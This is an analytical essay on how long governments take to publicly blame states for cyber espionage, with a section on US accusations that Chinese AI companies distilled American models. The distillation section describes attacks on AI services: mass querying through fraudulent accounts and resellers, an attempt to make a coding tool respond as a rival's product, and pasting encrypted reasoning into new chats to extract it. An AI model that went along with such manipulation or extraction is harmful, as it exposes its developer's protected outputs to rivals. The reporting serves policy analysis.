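Allies have to decide whose cases a joint statement will include. Europeans cared more about APT31 than about APT40. Finnish authorities had linked APT31 to a breach of their parliament, Norway's security police had blamed it for a breach of government systems, and two days after the joint statements France's cybersecurity agency warned of a large, ongoing APT31 campaign. Yet Britain was the only Five Eyes member to mention APT31. The EU named both groups, and Soesanto thinks it included APT40 as a favour to Washington. He calls the coordination "rather one sided".

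By 19 July, Washington had the charges, the technical advisory and its allies ready for a joint announcement. The charges had been on file for 52 days. As with the SolarWinds package in April, each addition gave the announcement more weight but was one more thing to wait for. The official also said that more countries would follow. A week later, Norway aligned itself with the EU declaration, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *EU-erklæring om Kina* (2021). Asked whether any country had refused to join, the official did not answer directly.

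### Salt Typhoon, 2024 to 2025

In late September 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to China had broken into American internet providers. On 25 October the FBI and CISA said they were investigating unauthorised access to telecommunications networks by actors affiliated with China. On 13 November they added that the hackers had compromised several companies and stolen customers' call records.

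The United States had now officially blamed China, about a month after the press did, without waiting for anybody else. Its allies came in later:

| Date | Who blamed China-linked hackers | Days since 25 October 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 October 2024 | FBI and CISA | 0 |
| 3 December 2024 | US agencies with those of Australia, Canada and New Zealand, in advice to telephone companies | 39 |
| 17 January 2025 | US Treasury, with sanctions on Sichuan Juxinhe, a Chinese technology company | 84 |
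| 27 August 2025 | Agencies of 13 countries, in a technical advisory | 306 |

The August signatories were the Five Eyes countries, Japan, the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. The NCSC listed three Chinese companies, including Sichuan Juxinhe, that it said provided cyber-related services to China's intelligence services. The US Treasury had sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe 222 days earlier.

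Seven signatories of the Salt Typhoon advisory belong to the EU, and its wording was much firmer than the EU's in 2021. That year, Germany only reposted the EU declaration, while Italy and Spain ignored it and publicised NATO's statement instead. Relations with China had changed since, but issuing an advisory probably also made firmer wording easier. An advisory is issued in the names of technical agencies, so ministers commit themselves to less. It also needs the consent only of those who sign, so the other twenty EU members, including France, did not have to agree.

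It is unclear how much of the ten months was spent persuading allies and how much on the technical work. Either way, the two-step approach made little difference to the American public, which had already heard who was responsible, but people in Germany or Spain had to wait until August 2025 to hear it from one of their own agencies.

### Why Viasat was faster

ITPro reports that Britain, the United States and the EU jointly blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, on 10 May 2022 for the 24 February attack on Viasat's modems. The attribution came 75 days after the attack. They also blamed the GRU for attacks on Ukrainian government websites on 13 January, 117 days before the announcement.

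The governments moved faster without lowering their standard of proof. The NCSC was "almost certain" that Russia was responsible, the same phrase it had used about a Chinese state-backed actor and Exchange. But the circumstances were easier. Nobody had to discover the attack, because it disabled modems across Europe and disrupted wind farms. It also came an hour before an invasion, so there was little doubt about who would benefit.

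The politics were easier as well. Western governments were already punishing Russia, and Britain had sanctioned the GRU and frozen Russian bank assets, so an accusation would not create new pressure to respond or put much more trade at risk. Sabotaging a civilian network is also harder to excuse than spying, which the accusing governments do themselves.

The EU blamed Russia by name, although all 27 governments had to agree and Soesanto had written only seven months earlier that the EU had no mechanism for collective attribution. The unanimity rule is therefore less of an obstacle when the governments already agree about which country they are accusing.

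Even 75 days may be longer than the evidence required. The announcement came on the first day of CYBERUK, the NCSC's annual conference, where the head of GCHQ gave a speech on why attackers should not act with impunity. The agencies could have been ready earlier and waited to announce at the conference.

### Attempts to speed up joint attribution

Each country can prepare its own procedure in advance, so that it already knows who decides when an ally asks it to join a statement. Rupp and Paulus report that a growing number of states are setting up national attribution processes and acquiring the skills to investigate for themselves. Both should help, because a country that cannot assess the evidence must either trust its ally or stay out of the statement.

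A formal procedure can add people who have to agree to an attribution. In 2018 Canada's signals intelligence agency published the country's attributions. The foreign ministry took over in about October 2020, and by April 2021 three ministers were signing them. Australia went from two ministers signing to three. Both countries' statements now carry more political weight, but there is no sign they come out sooner.

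The EU's main framework for joint responses is its 2017 "cyber diplomacy toolbox", which covers measures from declarations to sanctions. It gives diplomats a standard procedure, and a declaration can pass quickly. Soesanto objects that it lets governments avoid speaking for themselves. He argues that in July 2021 most of them hid behind "the weakest common denominator" when they could have published their own findings.

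Since then, one country has often made an accusation and its allies have then backed it. On 28 May 2025 NATO's *Statement of solidarity by the North Atlantic Council* (2025) recognised that the Czech government had blamed China, and specifically APT31, for a campaign against its foreign ministry. The European Union's *Cyber* (2025) also expressed solidarity and repeated the Czech finding that APT31 is associated with the MSS. In July, NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2025) condemned Russia's activities outright and recognised recent attributions to the GRU by Estonia, France, Britain and the United States.

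Seeking solidarity from allies is quicker than negotiating a joint statement for the accuser, which can settle its own wording and go ahead even if some allies hesitate. It also lets cautious governments support an ally without making a finding of their own. But solidarity adds no evidence, so recognition by 31 other governments gives someone who doubts the Czech investigation no new information. By contrast, Japan added a second opinion in 2021 when it made its own assessment of APT40.

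NATO could in principle go further and make an attribution of its own. Soesanto writes that it might do so through consultations under Article 4 of its treaty, by invoking collective defence under Article 5, or through a statement that every ally approves. He doubts that this would be worth the effort in peacetime, because other organisations are better placed to promote norms and a collective accusation by a military alliance makes most sense as a warning that members might strike back.

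The most ambitious proposal is a single international body for attribution, like the one in the RAND study by Davis and colleagues. Rupp and Paulus list other versions from 2014 onwards, including an Atlantic Council paper and a 2020 article by the law scholars Yuval Shany and Michael Schmitt. In theory, one trusted investigation would spare every ally from repeating the assessment.

A global attribution body would have difficulty getting governments to cooperate. Countries that will not share secret intelligence with 26 EU partners are unlikely to share it with such a body. Many also regard attribution as a matter of national security. Attribution was one of the disputes that kept a UN expert group from reaching agreement in 2017, and UN members have since agreed only that future work "could also consider" the subject.

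Leaving states out, as RAND proposes, would stop any government from blocking a finding. But investigators would have intercepted communications only if a government shared them, and they might take longer to reach a confident answer than the governments they were meant to speed up.

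## How long naming takes across all recorded cases

In the cases so far, governments took between 22 days (the US Treasury breach) and about 41 months (OPM) to name a state. Researchers have built collections of attributions, some with hundreds of entries, mostly to study who accuses whom and in what words. Only EuRepoC and Lee also studied timing, which is needed to find where in that range a typical case falls.

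### What the datasets show

EuRepoC's Attribution Tracker, the broadest dataset, covers attributions worldwide since 2022 by governments, companies and the hackers themselves. It counts each attribution separately, so an incident that a company and a ministry both blame on Russia appears twice. Most attributions come within four months of the incident's start, but some come after 50 months or more. Hackers' own claims and unofficial statements tend to come earlier than official statements and legal action.

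EuRepoC also reports that attribution is getting quicker. Part of this trend may not be real, because recent cases can only have a named culprit if they were attributed quickly. An intrusion that began in 2025, for example, cannot yet have a lag of 50 months. EuRepoC warns that old operations still awaiting attribution could change its averages.

Joint attributions are "exceptionally rare" in the tracker. Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp (2026) reviewed the same database in *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* and found none in 2025 for incidents against EU countries and five for incidents elsewhere. EU members took part in two of those five. These low numbers depend on a strict definition, which requires several countries to make one assessment together about a specific incident. The Salt Typhoon advisory of August 2025 had seven EU signatories but is not one of the two, probably because it described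 a whole campaign. The allies' 2021 statements on Exchange might not qualify either, since each government published its own text. Under a looser definition, joint statements are more common than the tracker suggests, but still uncommon.

Lee collected the US government's public attributions to other states from 2010 to 2020 and tested three explanations for why some came sooner than others. Relations with the accused state, domestic politics, and whether a company had already named the state had no systematic effect. In two case studies, the timing depended on how the agencies themselves worked. The cases were Operation Ababil, in which Iranian hackers flooded American banks' websites with traffic, and Dragonfly 2.0, a Russian campaign against energy companies.

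This is hard to reconcile with the shelved SolarWinds statement and the silence over OPM before a summit. Both accounts could be right, because politics can delay an accusation or speed it up, as with the 2014 charges, and these effects could cancel out across many cases. A collection of attributions also contains only cases in which the government eventually named a state, so Lee's test could not detect the strongest effect politics can have, which is to stop a government from ever naming the state publicly.

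The Congressional Research Service's list can be used to check roughly whether the agency matters. It covers campaigns against American targets between 2012 and 2025 that the US government has tied to a state. It uses only government sources and leaves out accusations for which officials published no supporting detail, such as who the victims were. A 2021 edition contained 23 campaigns, and the edition covering the years to 2024 contained 44.

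For each campaign, the list gives the years of activity and cites a government document that names the state. Among the 40 campaigns that ended in 2016 or later, the median gap between the first year of activity and the year of the cited document is two calendar years. The median is five years for the 19 campaigns where the document is a Justice Department announcement, mostly of criminal charges. It is one year for the other 21, where the documents are advisories, statements and one sanctions notice.

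That fits Lee's view that the agency matters, but the measure is crude. A single indictment often covers many years of hacking, which lengthens the gap. The cited document is also not always the first or firmest accusation. For the Democratic Party emails it is the July 2018 indictment, although the government had blamed Russia in October 2016. For SolarWinds it is the tentative January 2021 statement, not the formal one from April.

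The remaining collections contain little information about timing. Rupp and Paulus compared their 164 official attributions on 13 features, such as whether a government cited evidence, but did not include the lag. Paulus, Rupp and Herpig (2025) used the same 164 in *The Cyber Normative Power of the Factual* to study how accusations shape international norms. In *Opportunities for Public and Private Attribution of Cyber Operations*, Derian-Toth, Walsh and colleagues (2021) used the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker of state-sponsored operations for 2015 to March 2020. They found that attributors blamed China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for 75 per cent of the operations, and that the US government and American companies made the most attributions. They warn that they may have missed some because their source is in English.

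### Eleven espionage cases side by side

None of these collections gives the time from discovery to an official accusation for espionage alone. The table gives it for the main intrusions against American and British organisations described so far, ordered by lag. It leaves out the Viasat attack, which was sabotage, and the Democratic Party emails, which Russia's hackers stole and then published. It also leaves out the attempt on the OPCW, because Dutch officers stopped the hackers before they got in. For cases still without an official accusation, the lag is counted to 5 December 2026.

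| Intrusion | Discovery | First unofficial blame | Official attribution | Joint statement | Lag in days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Treasury | 8 December 2024 | None earlier | 30 December 2024 | None | 22 |
| Salt Typhoon | By late September 2024 | Late September 2024 | 25 October 2024 | 3 December 2024 | At least 30 or so |
| SolarWinds | By 8 December 2020 | 18 December 2020 | 15 April 2021 | 15 April 2021, with Britain | At least 128 |
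| Exchange | 6 January 2021 | None earlier by officials | 19 July 2021 | 19 July 2021 | 194 |
| Electoral Commission | October 2022 | August 2023, blaming Russia | 25 March 2024, blaming China | 25 March 2024 (borderline) | 511 to 541 |
| Equifax | 29 July 2017 | September 2017, as the work of a state | 10 February 2020 | None | 926 |
| OPM | April 2015 | 25 June 2015 | September 2018 | None | About 1,250 |
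| Aurora | Mid-December 2009 | None clear | None | None | About 6,200 so far |
| USDA | 16 November 2026 | 4 December 2026 | None | None | 19 so far |
| FBI crime database | 19 November 2026 | 4 December 2026 | None | None | 16 so far |
| Spy agencies' open-source system | By 24 November 2026 | 24 November 2026 | None | None | At least 11 so far |

Unofficial blame usually came much sooner, though for the Electoral Commission it pointed to a different country.

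Three of the four joint statements came out on the same day as the official attribution. Salt Typhoon is the exception, and its official attribution was the second fastest in the table.

### Counting from the break-in

EuRepoC measures the time to attribution from when the hackers first get in, which makes espionage look slow to attribute. Counting from then instead of from discovery adds months to the lags for the Electoral Commission and SolarWinds. It lengthens the Exchange lag only from 194 days to 197, because a security company spotted the attacks three days after the earliest known one.

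The longest gap in the Congressional Research Service's list is for Snake, malware that Russia's FSB used to spy on NATO countries from 2003. American agencies described it in an advisory 20 years later, in 2023, but the gap is not evidence that they took that long to decide who was responsible.

Researchers may count from the start of an operation because that is the date they can find. Rupp and Paulus note that governments often mention when an operation took place. Discovery dates come from more scattered sources, including regulators, company blogs, letters to Congress and leaked emails.

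The choice of starting point matters less for other kinds of attack. A victim notices within minutes if someone floods its website with traffic, and ransomware criminals announce themselves. Counting from the day of first access therefore exaggerates how much longer governments need to identify spies than other attackers.

### Companies and governments in one average

Mixing company and government attributions, by contrast, shortens the average time, because companies are usually quicker. For Exchange, an average of the time Microsoft took and the time governments took would match neither.

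In EuRepoC's data, most attributions from democracies are technical reports, with official statements a distant second. The data also include claims by criminals who take credit for their own attacks. Rottinger and colleagues found public attributions to a criminal group for 23 of the 41 ransomware attacks recorded in EU countries in 2025, and explain that such groups mostly name themselves while extorting their victims. These claims come quickly, but they don't show how long ministries take to name a state.

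The finding that most attributions come within four months is therefore mainly about companies and criminals. Five of the seven official attributions in the table above took longer, even though the count excludes the time before the hackers were discovered.

A single incident can have two different lags. Hackers breached Germany's air traffic control agency in August 2024, and media reports soon suggested that Russia was responsible. According to Rottinger and colleagues, the German government did not officially blame APT28, a Russian state-sponsored group, until 2025. Both dates are correct, but only the second shows how long the government took. Derian-Toth and colleagues also counted public and private attributions together, which suited their study of cooperation between the two.

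### The cases that nobody names

Seven of the eleven cases in the table have an official attribution, and the other four drop out of any average. The median lag of the seven is 194 days, the figure for Exchange, because three cases were quicker and three slower. (The mean is about 440 days, because OPM and Equifax pull it up.) The median changes a great deal depending on what happens to the others:

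| Cases counted | Number | Median lag in days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officially attributed | 7 | 194 |
| Officially attributed, leaving out OPM | 6 | 161 |
| Officially attributed, plus Aurora | 8 | About 360 |
| All eleven, if the US had named China for the November 2026 breaches on 6 December | 11 | 128 |
| All eleven, if it never does | 11 | 926 |

Aurora's lag is already longer than any completed one, so it ranks as the longest whether or not the United States ever names China. Including it as the eighth case nearly doubles the median, to about 360 days, which falls between the lags for Exchange and the Electoral Commission.

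Keeping unnamed cases in the ranking also makes the median less sensitive to disagreements over what counts as naming. Some readers may not count John Bolton's passing remark in 2018 as an official attribution of the OPM intrusion. Dropping OPM for that reason would lower the median to 161 days, although no government had acted any faster. Keeping it as an unfinished case, alongside Aurora, would leave the median at about 360 days.

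The three breaches from November 2026 are too recent to show whether naming will be fast or slow. So far we know only that their lags will exceed 11, 16 and 19 days, all below the shortest completed lag of 22 days. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they usually count each unfinished case only up to the last day of observation. Here, that means setting the three breaches aside for now, which leaves the figure of about 360 days for the other eight.

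Even that figure holds only if governments eventually name a state in most cases. If they name one in fewer than half, the median can't be given in days, because the typical intrusion is never officially attributed to a state.

EuRepoC's publications differ on how common unattributed incidents are. According to the tracker's notes, someone eventually attributes the vast majority of recorded incidents, while Rottinger and colleagues mention a "pattern of most incidents being unattributed". Timing may explain the difference, since Rottinger and colleagues were looking at 2025 a few weeks after it ended and the tracker's statement sets no time limit. The tracker also includes attributions by companies and by the hackers themselves. Neither statement gives the share of incidents that governments attribute, and neither can cover intrusions that never became public.

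The missing cases probably differ from the rest in a consistent way. Levite and Lee, in Levite and colleagues, observe that Western governments are generally reluctant to go public unless an incident is serious or already known, and they can point to some response. Ordinary spying that a government discovers for itself will often not meet these conditions. The EastWest Institute's *How the U.S. Is Trying to Shape Norms in Cyberspace* relays a Washington Post report that the United States responded with more restraint when hackers stole government data, partly to keep a distinction between traditional and commercial espionage. If so, a list of official attributions will overrepresent thefts of trade secrets relative to thefts of government files.

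*Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* argues that Western governments use attribution to express disapproval. If so, they may also choose which cases to attribute based on the message they want to send. *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* extends this concern about selection to companies, and concludes that commercial, legal and political constraints leave the public with a skewed picture of cyber conflict.

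### Why famous cases are a poor sample

The eleven cases were included because they were large or embarrassing and left enough records to be dated, so they are not a random sample of espionage intrusions. Some of the discovery dates are only the latest possible ones. For example, a government may have noticed Salt Typhoon weeks or months before newspapers reported it. An earlier discovery date would not change the median as long as the true lag was below 194 days, but it could easily change the ranking.

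Four of the eleven also led to a joint statement, though one was borderline. In 2025 EuRepoC recorded 480 operations against targets outside the EU and found only five joint attributions. Its definition is stricter and its data cover much more than espionage, but the difference is still large. Governments evidently form coalitions for well-known cases.

It is unclear whether fame makes a government name the state sooner or later. Publicity puts pressure on the government to speak and stops it from pretending that nothing happened. But famous cases are also more likely to involve sanctions, charges and coordination with allies, which slow naming down. The table leaves out most routine advisories, which are often the first time a government publicly links a technique to a state. The Congressional Research Service's list suggests that these advisories tend to come sooner after the hacking than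 criminal charges do, so the median might well have been lower if the table had included thirty of them.

The cases also come from two governments that are unusually willing to accuse other states. RUSI's *Public Cyber Attribution in the Global South* describes Indo-Pacific countries as more cautious, partly because of their foreign policy goals and a perception of Western double standards. If one of those governments found Chinese or American hackers in a ministry's network, it might well say nothing, and the intrusion would appear in a list like this only if a company or another government exposed it.

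## A close precedent: naming the companies accused of copying US models

None of the intrusions counted so far involved the theft of an AI model. The closest public case is a dispute over copying. Since January 2025, American officials and companies have accused Chinese AI developers of building their products with answers taken from American frontier models, the most capable of their day.

The technique is called distillation, which means training one AI model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. The copier opens accounts with the company that runs the stronger model, sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains on the answers. The copier never obtains the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because these stay on the owner's servers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a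 competitor's model against its terms of use, sometimes from a country where the competitor does not sell access. Anthropic, for example, does not offer Claude commercially in China.

Distillation doesn't require breaking into a network, so it isn't an intrusion, and the attribution lag doesn't strictly apply. The time the accusers took is still worth measuring, because they went through much the same stages.

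### From late 2024 to September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published their most detailed accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and dated the copying to "at least late 2024". The companies had allegedly extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

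Microsoft researchers had already seen extraction linked to DeepSeek in 2024, according to Just Security. DeepSeek's R1 model drew wide attention in January 2025 because it rivalled ChatGPT at a much lower cost, and that month David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, publicly accused the company of distillation. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, cites the remark as an early example of such accusations.

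Detailed company reports came a year later, in February 2026, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, blamed DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by name. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to build its own Kimi K3.

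The table counts from 31 December 2024, the last day that could be called late 2024, so every figure is a minimum.

| Date | Accuser | Accused | Days since 31 December 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | David Sacks | DeepSeek | 31 or fewer |
| 23 February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | 419 |
| 23 April 2026 | White House memo | Entities mostly based in China | 478 |
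| By 23 July 2026 | Michael Kratsios | Moonshot | 569 |
| 8 September 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI | Six companies | 616 |
| 30 September 2026 | OpenAI | People working for Moonshot | 638 |

The agencies therefore published their list at least 616 days, or about 20 months, after the earliest activity and 197 days after Anthropic's report. Governments named China as responsible for the Exchange attacks 139 days after Microsoft did. The 20-month delay applies only to DeepSeek. The agencies date Moonshot's copying to mid-2025 and Alibaba's and MiniMax's to late 2025, so those delays were closer to nine to fifteen months.

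Identifying the companies does not seem to account for the whole delay. In the April memo, which PC Gamer quotes from the Financial Times, the White House wrote that the government had "information indicating" such campaigns. TechRadar reported soon afterwards that a State Department cable had named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and asked American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. So officials were naming three of the six companies to one another about four months before the public advisory. They may have spent the summer on the other three, on the technical detail or on clearance, but no public source shows which.

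The memo came out shortly before President Trump's May visit to Beijing, and the advisory a few weeks before planned talks between Trump and Xi. In 2015, diplomacy may have kept Washington quiet over OPM. This time officials made accusations publicly, but they limited what they accused the Chinese government of.

### How far Washington blamed Beijing

The agencies presented the companies' role as fact and hedged only on the state's, writing that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out how cautious this was for so specific a document, since being aware of the copying is very different from directing it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* described the practice as tacitly encouraged by Beijing but not directed by it, a somewhat stronger claim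 than awareness.

Healey's scale of state responsibility places a government that knows what private companies are doing and lets them continue far from one that orders them to do it. Rupp and Paulus's definition of a public attribution requires state direction or control when the hackers are private. By that test, the United States has named six companies but no state.

Headlines blurred the difference between entities based in China and the Chinese state, as they did with Britain's statement on the Electoral Commission. The April memo blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China", but Axios wrote of "China-backed actors", and the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* blamed China itself.

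The limited accusation also required only a limited response. The Washington Examiner reported that the White House planned to warn American companies, help them coordinate and look for ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that this would frighten Chinese developers. Just Security's contributors wanted the government to escalate in phases, using trade restrictions and a new executive order on sanctions. The Next Web observed that technical advisories of this kind tend to appear shortly before officials start discussing sanctions.

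### The evidence the accusers offered

Anthropic gave the fullest account of how it identified the companies. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, about one per cent of the total, to DeepSeek.

A single account's activity rarely reveals that someone is copying a model. CyberScoop reported on another campaign, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, in which 25,000 accounts had 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks. That averages about 27 exchanges a day per account, which a busy programmer could match. Anthropic noticed hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of near-identical prompts about the same narrow skill. Resellers made this pattern harder to see by mixing the copiers' traffic with that of unrelated customers,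 and one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

Anthropic then had to connect the accounts to a company. It used internet addresses, the technical data attached to each request and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's copying in progress and compared the timing with the company's published product plans. Anthropic claimed "high confidence" in all three findings but published none of the addresses or request data, so outsiders must rely on its description.

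Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. The accused companies are its competitors, and in the same post it argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting China's access to advanced chips, a policy it has long supported. This is a good reason to want someone else to check the findings, though it doesn't make them wrong.

The agencies could have provided that check. They did list the American models that each company had copied, and they described how traffic passed through proxy resellers called "transfer stations" and switched routes when a provider blocked one. They also said MiniMax had tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into responding as if it were a MiniMax product. But they showed no logs and did not separate what the American companies had told them from what they had found themselves. If most of the advisory came from Anthropic and OpenAI, the three agencies'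 names on it add less confirmation than they appear to.

The dates in the DeepSeek passage also don't fit together. The agencies say DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the models they list include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of that September. R1 first came out in January 2025, before most of the models on the list. DeepSeek kept updating R1 and V3 during 2025, so the list may be right and the period wrong. It is still a careless mistake in a document meant to settle an argument, and it came less than two weeks after the Justice Department had to correct its announcement about Chinese hacking platforms.

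The agencies' further claim, that distillation was the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' work and not a supplement to it, is much harder to prove. An American company's logs can show what somebody asked Claude, but not how much of the answers went into training or how good the resulting model would have been without them. Proving that would take evidence from inside the Chinese companies.

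### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, concerned a more unusual method. The operators wanted the model's protected reasoning, the working notes it produces before answering, which users do not normally see. Johnson (2026) explains in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that they copied the encrypted notes from one conversation, pasted them into another and asked the model to write them out in plain text. OpenAI stressed that nobody had broken its encryption, entered a database or reached stored conversations.

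OpenAI dated the first activity to 1 July 2026. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four per user. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the campaign. It published its findings 64 days later, 91 days after the first activity. Anthropic also took about two months to report the Chinese hackers who misused Claude in 2025.

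OpenAI blamed people working on behalf of Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity but was unsure whether all of it was connected. Johnson noted that the post gave no technical evidence or reasoning for this link. When asked, OpenAI declined to share more "for security reasons". Companies usually publish more detail than governments do, but OpenAI did not here, perhaps because it feared teaching other copiers to avoid detection.

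### Replies from Moonshot and Beijing

The July accusation against Moonshot was the fastest. According to a Moonshot employee, Anthropic released Fable on 1 July, so Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying it at most about 22 days after copying could have begun. He published little to support the claim, and Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers objected to the lack of evidence.

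The employee, Randy Xia, used the same dates to defend Moonshot. *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a Chinese financial news report from 华尔街见闻, says Xia pointed out that K3 launched on 15 July and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record. On 21 July Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, also denied online rumours that K3 was a distilled model and credited the improvement to original architecture, according to 李 (2026) in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. The same article reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, a critic of the model's open release, conceded that distillation could not explain its performance.

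These replies are a good answer to the claim that K3 is simply a copy of Fable, but they don't rule out the narrower charge, which the agencies repeated in September, that Moonshot used "significant" Fable data in K3's training. A developer can design an original architecture and still train it on the answers of another company's model, and it can add new examples in the last weeks before a launch. Anthropic saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Only Moonshot's training records could settle the matter, and Moonshot has no obvious reason to publish them.

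None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment after the September advisory. The Chinese government did reply, as it had in April, when its embassy in Washington called the White House memo "pure slander", and in July, when it insisted that China's AI progress was its own (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes the foreign ministry's appeal to Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". The ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, also said she had not read the specific reports (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026).

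The commerce ministry made a more serious argument the same day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that its spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the claims as a pretext to act against Chinese companies. The charge of a double standard has some force because, as CyberScoop pointed out, artists, authors and media organisations are suing American developers for training on their work without permission. The agencies answer that distillation is legitimate in general, but that the Chinese campaigns differ in scale, in their use of disguised accounts and in their targeting of restricted abilities. The United States faced a similar problem over the OPM files,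 when it was reluctant to condemn spying that it also did. This time it drew a distinction and made the accusation.

### What would be the same if someone stole the weights

A private company would again hold most of the evidence. The government would depend on that company to notice the theft, keep its logs and share them, much as it depended on the hundred or so owners of compromised networks after SolarWinds. In February Anthropic said it was already passing technical indicators to other developers, cloud providers and the authorities, so the leading American companies have a channel for sharing such evidence.

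The accuser and the accused would probably also be commercial rivals. Some people would discount a company's word for that reason, as they did with Kimi K3, and a government that repeated it without its own evidence would not persuade them. If a Chinese company turned out to have the weights, investigators would still have to work out whether the state had ordered the theft, helped with it or merely known about it. After at least 20 months of work on distillation, the agencies had concluded only that the state was "likely" aware of it.

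Stealing a model's weights would leave very different evidence from distilling it. A distiller has to use the victim's own service repeatedly, for weeks or months, through accounts that leave payment details and request data behind. Anthropic could identify individual researchers because they had used such accounts. A thief who copies the weights needs to succeed only once and would not open an account, so investigators would have to follow a trail of hacked machines like the one in Lin's example. The victim of distillation can also act before anyone knows who is responsible, by banning accounts or, as the agencies advised, by subtly altering its answers to suspected copiers. (The Next Web objected that an innocent customer would get worse answers without finding out.) Neither measure works on a model that the thief can run on other computers.

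A break-in might be easier to attribute to a state than distillation in one respect. Intruders who reach a well-defended network bring tools and habits that investigators may recognise from hacking groups already tied to a state, whereas distillers used commercial resellers that anybody could pay, which reveals little about a government's role.

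## What the delay means if a frontier model is stolen

As of 5 December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly reported a state stealing the weights of a frontier model. Such a theft could still have happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and an owner who does notice may keep quiet.

### The closest cases, and how well developers guard the weights

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its designs, but did not reach the models. OpenAI told its staff and board that April. It did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a government. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024.

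In May 2022 Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account. Google did not find the copies until December 2023, and a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage in January 2026.

In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms used a flaw in a data platform to get a key to several Anthropic models, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had kept from general release. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights. In September, CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI.

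On 4 December the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The scale comes from a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights, and each level describes the attackers a developer could probably stop. Level 3 is enough against criminal gangs. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the best state hackers, and level 5 should stop most of those states' top-priority operations.

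Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a good reason to doubt the exact grade, but Anthropic agrees with the main finding. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company said its protections did not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers who use chains of unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer could yet stop them.

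The protections it does have include limits on how much data can leave its network, a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, and hardware security keys. It listed ten protections in all and withheld caveats about six. Data centres are another weak point. According to a 2025 report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, thieves could steal models from the leading sites, and some sites could never be brought up to the necessary standard.

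Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that better security would involve cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These measures could slow the development of new models.

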